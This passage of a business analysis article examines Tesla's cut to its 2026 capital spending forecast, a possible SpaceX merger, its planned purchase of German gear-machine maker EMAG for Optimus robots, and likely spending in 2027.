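Cutting $5 billion from the spending forecast would not strengthen Tesla much. The company was worth about $1.5 trillion, so $5 billion is around 0.3% of its value, and spending the money on useful factories would not have destroyed that value. The cash would also make little difference to a combined Tesla and SpaceX. Monteiro said SpaceX was preparing to invest up to $40 billion in a single quarter, and at that rate $5 billion would last about 11 days.

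A merger could slow spending in a less calculated way. If Tesla might soon share SpaceX's data centres and chip factory, it has reason to wait before ordering equipment that the combined company might not need. This could affect spending in the fourth quarter and in 2027, but it probably explains little of the third quarter, when much of the spending would have depended on orders Tesla had placed months before.

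Late payment probably accounts for about a fifth of the cut, and slow projects and late equipment probably account for most of the rest. The April forecast may also have been too ambitious. Tesla spent well below analysts' estimates in two of the year's first three quarters, and those estimates were based largely on the company's own forecasts.

Investors had seemed to dislike the higher forecast in April, but they didn't welcome the lower one either. The shares rose 2% after the results, then reversed, and were down 5% before trading opened the next day. Tesla traded at 188 times its expected earnings, compared with about 7 for Ford and 5 for General Motors. Its share price therefore depends mostly on products it has yet to make in volume, and the cash it keeps because those products are late does little to make up for the delay.

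### The plan to buy EMAG

In late November, Tesla asked Germany's competition authority for permission to buy EMAG, a machine-tool maker near Stuttgart. EMAG's machines cut the small gears used in humanoid robots, and Tesla had admitted on the October call that Optimus's custom gears had reliability problems, according to The News International's *Tesla moves to acquire German robotics supplier EMAG to boost Optimus* (2026).

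A robot's joints need such gears because an electric motor spins fast with little force, while an arm has to move slowly with a lot of force. One common solution is a harmonic reducer. The motor turns an oval plug inside a thin, flexible steel cup with teeth on the outside. The plug presses the cup against a rigid ring that has two more teeth than the cup, so each turn of the motor shifts the cup by two teeth. If the cup has 200 teeth, the motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint (200 ÷ 2). But the cup bends with every turn of the motor, so a small machining error can make it wear out or crack early.

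The purchase supports the view that Tesla is behind schedule with Optimus but not giving up on it. Owning EMAG could help Tesla's engineers change a gear and the machine that cuts it at the same time, instead of waiting for a supplier. The purchase won't solve the problems with training data, and better gears solve only part of the problem with the hands.

Tesla hasn't disclosed the price, but German media expect only about 220 employees to move to Tesla, so the deal is probably small next to a $20 billion budget. Like the SpaceX stake, it shouldn't count towards that budget.

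### Spending in 2027

Tesla has not given a figure for its 2027 capital expenditure. In July Taneja said that this spending would grow for the next two or three years, and J.P. Morgan's analysts concluded from the October call that it would ramp up in 2027 and 2028. They expected the money to go to robotaxis, Optimus, AI computing and the Terafab.

In July, Taneja's promise that spending would grow implied that Tesla would spend more than $25 billion in 2027. Now that the 2026 forecast is back to $20 billion, spending $22 billion would fulfill that promise.

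If Tesla instead spent $25 billion in 2027 plus the $5 billion it had put off, the total would be $30 billion. Its operations brought in $18.7 billion over the four quarters to September, which at that rate would leave a gap of about $11 billion. Tesla could cover this from its cash or from the loans of up to $30 billion it was arranging in July. It could hardly cover such a gap every year while also paying for a large share of the Terafab.
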